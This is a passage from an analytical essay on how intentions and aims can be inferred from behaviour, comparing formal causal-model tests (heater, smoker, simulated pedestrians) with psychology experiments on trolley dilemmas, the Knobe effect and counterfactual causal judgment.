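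Some agents leave no such dependence. Setting the heater at random does not make it depend on the weather, though it may change how often the heater is on. An agent leaves no trace if it sets the heater exactly as the undisturbed system would have. Compagno and Zennaro compare this last case to the philosophical puzzle of distinguishing an anaesthetised arm that falls from an arm its owner lowers at the same speed. They accept that their test can miss agents, but say an unexpected dependence is enough to reveal one.

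We can infer intentions from recorded behaviour only if there are no hidden common causes. Suppose low air pressure brings bad weather and also closes a corroded switch on the heater. The heater then comes on in bad weather, and the records look just as they would if a person were controlling it. We could tell the two apart by warming the room with a second heater during a storm. A person would leave the first heater off, but the faulty switch would still turn it on.

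A thermostat would pass that test too. Compagno concedes that a final model cannot establish by itself that an event is an action. The researcher has to decide that first, and Compagno recommends looking for aims only when there is no simpler explanation. From the heater data alone, a researcher can conclude that something regulates the temperature, but not that someone wants the room to be warm.

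### The smoker

The second example is about inferring an agent's goal, assuming that there is an agent. Compagno and Zennaro propose intervening in turn on the smoker's pleasure and on the tar in his lungs. If he smokes for pleasure, altering the pleasure will change whether he smokes, but altering the tar will not.

In the simulation, smoking adds 0.5 to a pleasure score that otherwise averages 1, and 0.3 to a damage score that otherwise averages 0. Both scores also vary at random. The agent smokes if the pleasure score in the undisturbed copy is above 1. By these equations, it smokes about 60% of the time. Fixing the damage score at 0 doesn't change this figure, but fixing the pleasure score at 0 reduces it to zero, because the pleasure score is then never above 1. The experiment correctly identifies pleasure as the variable the agent responds to.

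If we fix the pleasure at 2, however, the agent smokes all the time, although it would have had the pleasure anyway. Someone who smoked to get pleasure would have less reason to smoke if the pleasure were certain. This test identified the payment as Bob's aim, and the simulated smoker fails it. The agent that controls the heater acts when its goal variable would otherwise be low, whereas the smoker acts when its own would otherwise be high. Compagno and Zennaro's procedure gives the same kind of result for both, because it checks only whether the agent responds, not in which direction. To learn whether the agent wants more pleasure or less, or merely treats pleasure as a signal to smoke, we also have to examine the rule f.

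The proof covers simple forks like this one, in which the action has separate effects that do not influence each other. In Bob's case, the garage and the payment lie on one causal chain. Preventing the garage from burning also prevents the payment, so if the payment is his goal variable, he would respond to an intervention on either one. The experimenter would have to alter each one without affecting the other.

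### What the agent knows and how fast it acts

Compagno and Zennaro have to assume that the agent knows the true causal graph, partly because they don't represent its beliefs separately. In *A Counterfactual View of Intention*, Compagno says that if someone performed magical rites to stay healthy, his intention would not be observable, because the rites have no effect. This seems too strong. If he performs them whenever he feels ill, an observer could see from the records that rites follow illness and guess why. A final model can't represent his aim because its goal variable must be something that the action really affects. Ward and colleagues' subjective models can represent it.

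The second assumption is that background conditions stay the same while the agent acts. Otherwise the two copies of the system would not share them. Suppose the heater never comes on by itself, so the agent turns it on exactly when the weather is bad, but the weather changes with probability *q* before anyone records it. If good and bad weather are equally common, the records show the heater on with probability 1 − *q* in bad weather and *q* in good weather. The agent is easy to detect when *q* = 0.1, but when *q* = 0.5 both probabilities are one half, so the heater's state is independent of the recorded weather even though the agent follows the same rule.

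### Editing an agent's inferred beliefs

Another approach is to train a neural network to infer beliefs and desires, then change them to see how its predictions respond. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulate pedestrians who visit 24 places of six kinds, such as places to eat. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and may falsely believe that some places are closed. For each trip, the simulator picks a kind of place according to the pedestrian's preferences, picks one of that kind that the pedestrian believes is open, and generates a close-to-shortest route to it.

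The network learns from 2,040 trips by 15 pedestrians. During training it receives their true preferences and beliefs, which it must later infer from their routes alone. It predicts a destination using only the inferred preferences and beliefs and the current route, so a researcher can edit a preference or belief directly and see how the prediction changes.

Halfway through a trip, the network predicted the correct destination 36% of the time, compared with 35% for an inverse-planning method that assumed nearly shortest routes. With the complete route, inverse planning was correct 93% of the time and the network 56%. The comparison favours inverse planning because its assumption about routes was correct, but it shows how much such an assumption can improve predictions when it holds.

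Editing desires worked well. Replacing a pedestrian's inferred preferences with a preference for another kind of place raised the predicted probability of going to such places by an average of 0.13 to 0.34. Editing beliefs had much less effect. When the researchers marked the true destination as closed, its predicted probability fell by only 0.015 for familiar pedestrians and 0.024 for new ones. In the simulator, pedestrians never set out for a place they believe is closed, so a network that had fully learned this rule would have cut the probability almost to zero.

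Doering and colleagues also compared the destination the network predicted after an edit with the one the simulator chose for a pedestrian in the edited state. The two matched in 6% to 22% of cases, depending on the type of edit and how many false beliefs the pedestrians had. The simulator's choice was among the network's top five in 33% to 47% of cases, clearly better than chance. Removing beliefs from the network changed its accuracy at predicting destinations by less than one percentage point. A system can evidently predict behaviour quite well while representing beliefs badly, so good predictions are weak evidence that it has inferred the right mental states.

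The experiment avoids the problem of separating aims from errors by supplying the correct answers during training. Doering and colleagues say that behaviour alone would not identify the inferred states, and that they can check them because the simulator records the true ones. They also assume that pedestrians are approximately rational and that there are no hidden common causes. Nobody has a record of real people's beliefs, so the researchers suggest using events that change what people believe at a known time, such as a public announcement that a service has been disrupted. A commuter who starts avoiding a station just after the announcement probably believes that it is closed, whereas one who was already avoiding it may simply dislike it.

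## Whether people judge intentions in this way

People judge every day whether someone meant to do something, without using a formal model. Their judgments matter here because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, like Ward and colleagues, often reject a definition when its answer seems wrong to them. Psychologists can test whether other people share those intuitions.

### Hank at the switch

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked 100 people online about Hank, who throws a switch that sends a runaway trolley from a main track onto a side track. In 11 versions of the story, the tracks held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother, and at least one track held a single person. Participants said whether throwing the switch was morally permissible, whether Hank threw it "in order to kill" the people on the side track, and whether he threw it "in order to not kill" those on the main track. They also used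 a slider to show whether they thought Hank valued all lives equally or only loved ones.

In every version, participants were more likely to say that Hank acted to save people than that he acted to kill them, although he did both. They were most likely to say he acted to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when his brother was on the side track. They found his act more permissible the more people it saved and the fewer it killed, and less permissible if it killed his brother. They found saving his brother less permissible the more strangers died as a result.

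The model finds Hank's intention by deleting nodes. It then predicts permissibility judgments by giving a weight of 0.8 to how unlikely he is to have intended harm and 0.2 to the number of lives saved minus lives lost. Its predictions correlated with participants' average answers at R = 0.97 with five adjustable parameters and R = 0.95 with three.

These correlations are high, but the model had little to predict. There were 11 averages for each yes-or-no question and six for the slider, and most rise or fall steadily with the numbers on the tracks. Many models with a few adjustable parameters could do well on such data. Having 100 participants makes each average more precise but doesn't add cases.

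The model's fit also depends partly on random variation, which the five parameters don't capture. The earlier hand calculation ignored this variation and implied that Hank certainly intends to kill if he sacrifices two strangers to save one, but participants disagreed. The full model multiplies the value of each track by a random number. If these numbers follow an exponential distribution, a well-meaning Hank would sacrifice two people for one a third of the time, and the probability that he intends to kill falls from 1 to about 0.29.

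A more serious limitation is that all 11 stories have the same causal structure, in which killing the people on the side track never helps to save anyone. In the model, if Hank throws the switch, he intends to kill those people if and only if he wants them dead. A simpler model that skipped the deletion of nodes and checked only whether he wanted them dead would make the same predictions. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people infer desires from actions, but it doesn't test the counterfactual definition of intention. Comparison with the paper's rival models doesn't test it either, because they predict permissibility from the intention alone or the number of lives alone.

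The definition would matter in the loop case, where Hank could intend to hit the man without wanting him dead. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues checked this case only qualitatively, against earlier studies of permissibility. They left an experiment on the case with two switches to future work.

### The chairman and the environment

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a short story to read. In it, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new program will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The program goes ahead and harms the environment. Other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

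Knobe repeated the experiment with 42 people, using a story about a lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill. The lieutenant's order either moves soldiers into the enemy's line of fire or takes them out of it.

| Side effect | Participants who called it intentional |
| --- | --- |
| The chairman harms the environment | 82% |
| The chairman helps the environment | 23% |
| The lieutenant puts soldiers in the line of fire | 77% |
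| The lieutenant takes soldiers out of the line of fire | 30% |

On a scale from 0 to 6, participants gave the agents an average of 4.8 for blame in the harmful stories and 1.4 for praise in the helpful ones. Knobe suggests that this difference may explain why participants judged intentions differently in the two kinds of story. *The Knobe Effect* lists replications with other stories, cultures and age groups.

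The formal tests give the same result for both chairmen. Each would start the program even if its effect on the environment were certain to happen anyway, so the effect is not one of his reasons for starting it. Since neither chairman cares about the environment, a modeller could swap "harm" and "help" without changing any utilities.

Some psychologists explain the asymmetry with a different kind of causal model, which represents how an observer thinks about the agent. Sloman, Fernbach and Ewing (2012), in *A Causal Model of Intentionality Judgment*, use a Bayesian network that links mental states, actions and consequences. An observer can work back from an action to the desire behind it, or start from the agent's character. They predicted that people would infer a desire from the action only if they knew the agent's main objective, and three experiments supported this. Their model fitted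 the judgements reasonably well and had no free parameters that could be tuned to the answers. *Intentionality, evaluative judgments, and Causal Structure* (2013) offers another causal explanation, based on the social pressure against actions that lead to bad outcomes.

Quillien and German (2021), in *A simple definition of 'intentionally'*, propose that people call an outcome intentional to the extent that the agent's attitude towards it caused it, in the way that attitudes normally cause actions. On this account, when a chairman who is indifferent to the environment approves a program that harms it, people judge whether his attitude caused the harm by imagining a chairman with a more normal attitude. A chairman who cared enough about the environment would have rejected the program, so the indifference made a difference. If the program helps the environment, he would have approved it with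 either attitude, so his indifference made no difference.

In a test of this prediction, 198 people rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 9. Agreement that the chairman's indifference caused the outcome averaged 7.2 for harm and 4.4 for help. Agreement that he brought it about intentionally averaged 7.3 for harm and 3.1 for help. These results fit the prediction, but everyone rated causation first, which may have influenced their ratings of intention. The difference between harm and help was also larger for intention than for causation, so judgements of causation may not fully explain judgements of intention.

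In another study, 195 people read 19 short sentences about a woman called Anne, such as "Anne was sweating". Half rated how intentional each event was, and half rated how much it depended on her wanting it to happen. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.96.

Quillien and German also tried a version of Chisholm's story about Louis and his uncle on 201 people. Alice is driving to buy a gun to kill Bob when she runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be Bob. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the statement that she killed him intentionally at 2.8 on average, compared with 6.8 in a version where she recognised him and stepped on the gas. They also rated her desire to kill him as much less of a cause in the accident version, although Bob would have lived without it. The accident is also unintentional under both main formal definitions.

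According to many older theories, acting intentionally requires believing that the action will succeed. In a study with 66 participants, one story described a bowler who thinks he has almost no chance of knocking over some pins, tries anyway and succeeds. Across this and two similar stories, participants rated the agent's belief in success at 2.2 out of 7 but the intentionality of the result at 4.6. This supports Ashton's view that an intended result need not be likely.

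### "Intentionally" and "in order to"

A defender of the formal tests can reply that Knobe asked a different question. He asked whether the chairman harmed the environment *intentionally*, whereas Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked whether Hank acted *in order to* kill. In the story, the chairman wants only profit, so a participant can consistently call the harm intentional and deny that he started the program in order to cause it. As Knobe points out, Michael Bratman's account also allows people to bring about some side effects intentionally.

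Bob's case shows the difference. Under Quillien and German's definition, what matters is whether the outcome would change if his attitude toward it did. If he had given the loss of Alice's car a weight of 7 instead of 2, lighting the fire would have been worth 8 − 7 − 1 = 0 to him and refraining 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, so he would have refrained and the car would probably have survived. By their definition, then, he may well have destroyed it intentionally. The formal test varies the outcome instead of the attitude, and by that test the loss is a side effect.

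I think this reply succeeds, but it also means that good results for a theory of "intentionally" do not support a definition of acting "in order to".

Another reply is that people call the harm intentional as a way of saying that the chairman is to blame. Quillien and German attribute a view of this kind to Adams and Steadman. Knobe notes that these critics accept his finding about how people use the word. They question what it reveals about the concept.

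### What people imagine

The formal tests compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and there is good evidence that people make the same comparison when they judge causes. *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) reviews experiments with animated balls. One group judged whether ball A caused ball B to go through a gate, and another judged whether B would have missed without A. Their average answers across 18 clips correlated at 0.96. In some pairs of clips the balls collided in the same way, but judgements differed because the outcome without A would have been different. This counts against the force dynamics model, which is based only on the forces actually at work. Eye-tracking showed that people often looked along the path B would have taken without A when judging causation, but did so much less when asked only where B went.

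Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg extended this to agents in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments about social agents*. In their first experiment, 150 people in three groups watched a player take one of two paths to a star, past doors that opened and closed at random. Judgements that the player won or lost because of the chosen path correlated at 0.96 with judgements of what would have happened on the other path, but at only 0.21 with predictions people made before seeing the doors move. A rival model that used only the result and the final position of the doors reached 0.90, and its typical error was smaller. But it had more free parameters and could not account for whether a door had opened early enough to matter.

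In the second experiment, another 150 people watched a red player try to reach the star while a blue player could move boxes to help or hinder. In one clip, blue pushed a box into red's path although another box already blocked the goal. Participants thought red would have failed anyway, but still tended to say red failed because of blue. Adding blue's apparent intention to the model improved its predictions.

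In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg then asked participants how responsible blue was for the result. In one experiment, 200 participants saw simple players. In another, 150 participants saw players who could anticipate each other, so blue could pretend to help. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and participants' average answers.

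| What the model uses | Causation | Responsibility, simple players | Responsibility, players who anticipate each other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What would have happened without blue | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Blue's intention | not reported | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Visible features, such as number of steps | not reported | 0.65 | 0.50 |

With simple players, the correlation fell to 0.74 when blue's effort replaced intention in the model. The model with both factors also best predicted the judgments of 30 of the 50 individuals who judged responsibility. In the other experiment it did this for only 14 of 50, although it still fitted the averages best. A model can therefore match a group's average without describing how most of its members think, which is another reason to be cautious about the trolley results.

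These experiments support two parts of the formal approach, inferring aims from actions and comparing what happened with an alternative. They don't show that people separate intended outcomes from side effects by imagining that an outcome was guaranteed. The models represent blue's intention as the value it places on red's success, and they measure what blue changed by removing blue. They don't test whether blue would still have moved the box if red had been certain to reach the star.

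### Learning causes from intentions

People also reason in the other direction, from what an agent seems to intend to how the world works. Teo and Ong (2021), in *Learning from Agentic Actions*, showed 171 people an animation in which an agent pushes a blue box and then a pink one, and nine seconds later a door opens. The agent was a man in one version and a robot vacuum cleaner in another, and in a third the man pushed the blue box and the robot pushed the pink one.

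Participants who saw the man push both boxes were more likely than the others to think that pushing blue and then pink had opened the door, though the difference from the robot was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). When the man and the robot each pushed one box, participants favoured the man's box. A model in which the agent acts on correct beliefs about the door fitted the ratings for the man very well. The rival model, in which the actions are unrelated to any belief or goal, fitted the ratings for the robot badly. Teo and Ong got a good fit for the robot by mixing the two models, with a weight of 0.9 on the first, but they chose that weight after seeing the data. They also accept that people may simply favour explanations that involve both boxes, whoever pushes them.

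Assuming that agents know what they are doing helps people learn quickly, but it can mislead them. Someone who assumed this and watched a man perform magical rites to stay healthy would conclude that the rites worked.

### Predicting an ascription and justifying it

Participants rated the robot's intention to open the door at 5.7 out of 7, not far below the man's 6.4. A model that predicted both ratings exactly would describe how people interpret the animation, but it would not show that a robot vacuum cleaner intends to open doors. Knobe says ordinary language is not "a court of final appeal" on whether side effects are intentional. Quillien and German likewise say they are defining the everyday concept, not intentional action itself.

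We can't check whether participants were right about Hank, because his story doesn't specify his desires. Wu and colleagues could check their participants' answers, since they had programmed blue either to help or to hinder. In their third experiment, with 100 people, some participants saw blue hinder red in the same way twice and others saw only the second occasion. Those who saw both were more divided about what blue intended, although they had more evidence of its programmed goal. A psychological theory should explain that disagreement, whereas a theory of correct ascription should let us determine which participants were wrong. But blue's programmed goal shows who was wrong only if intending to hinder someone amounts to placing a negative value on their success, and participants' ratings cannot establish that.
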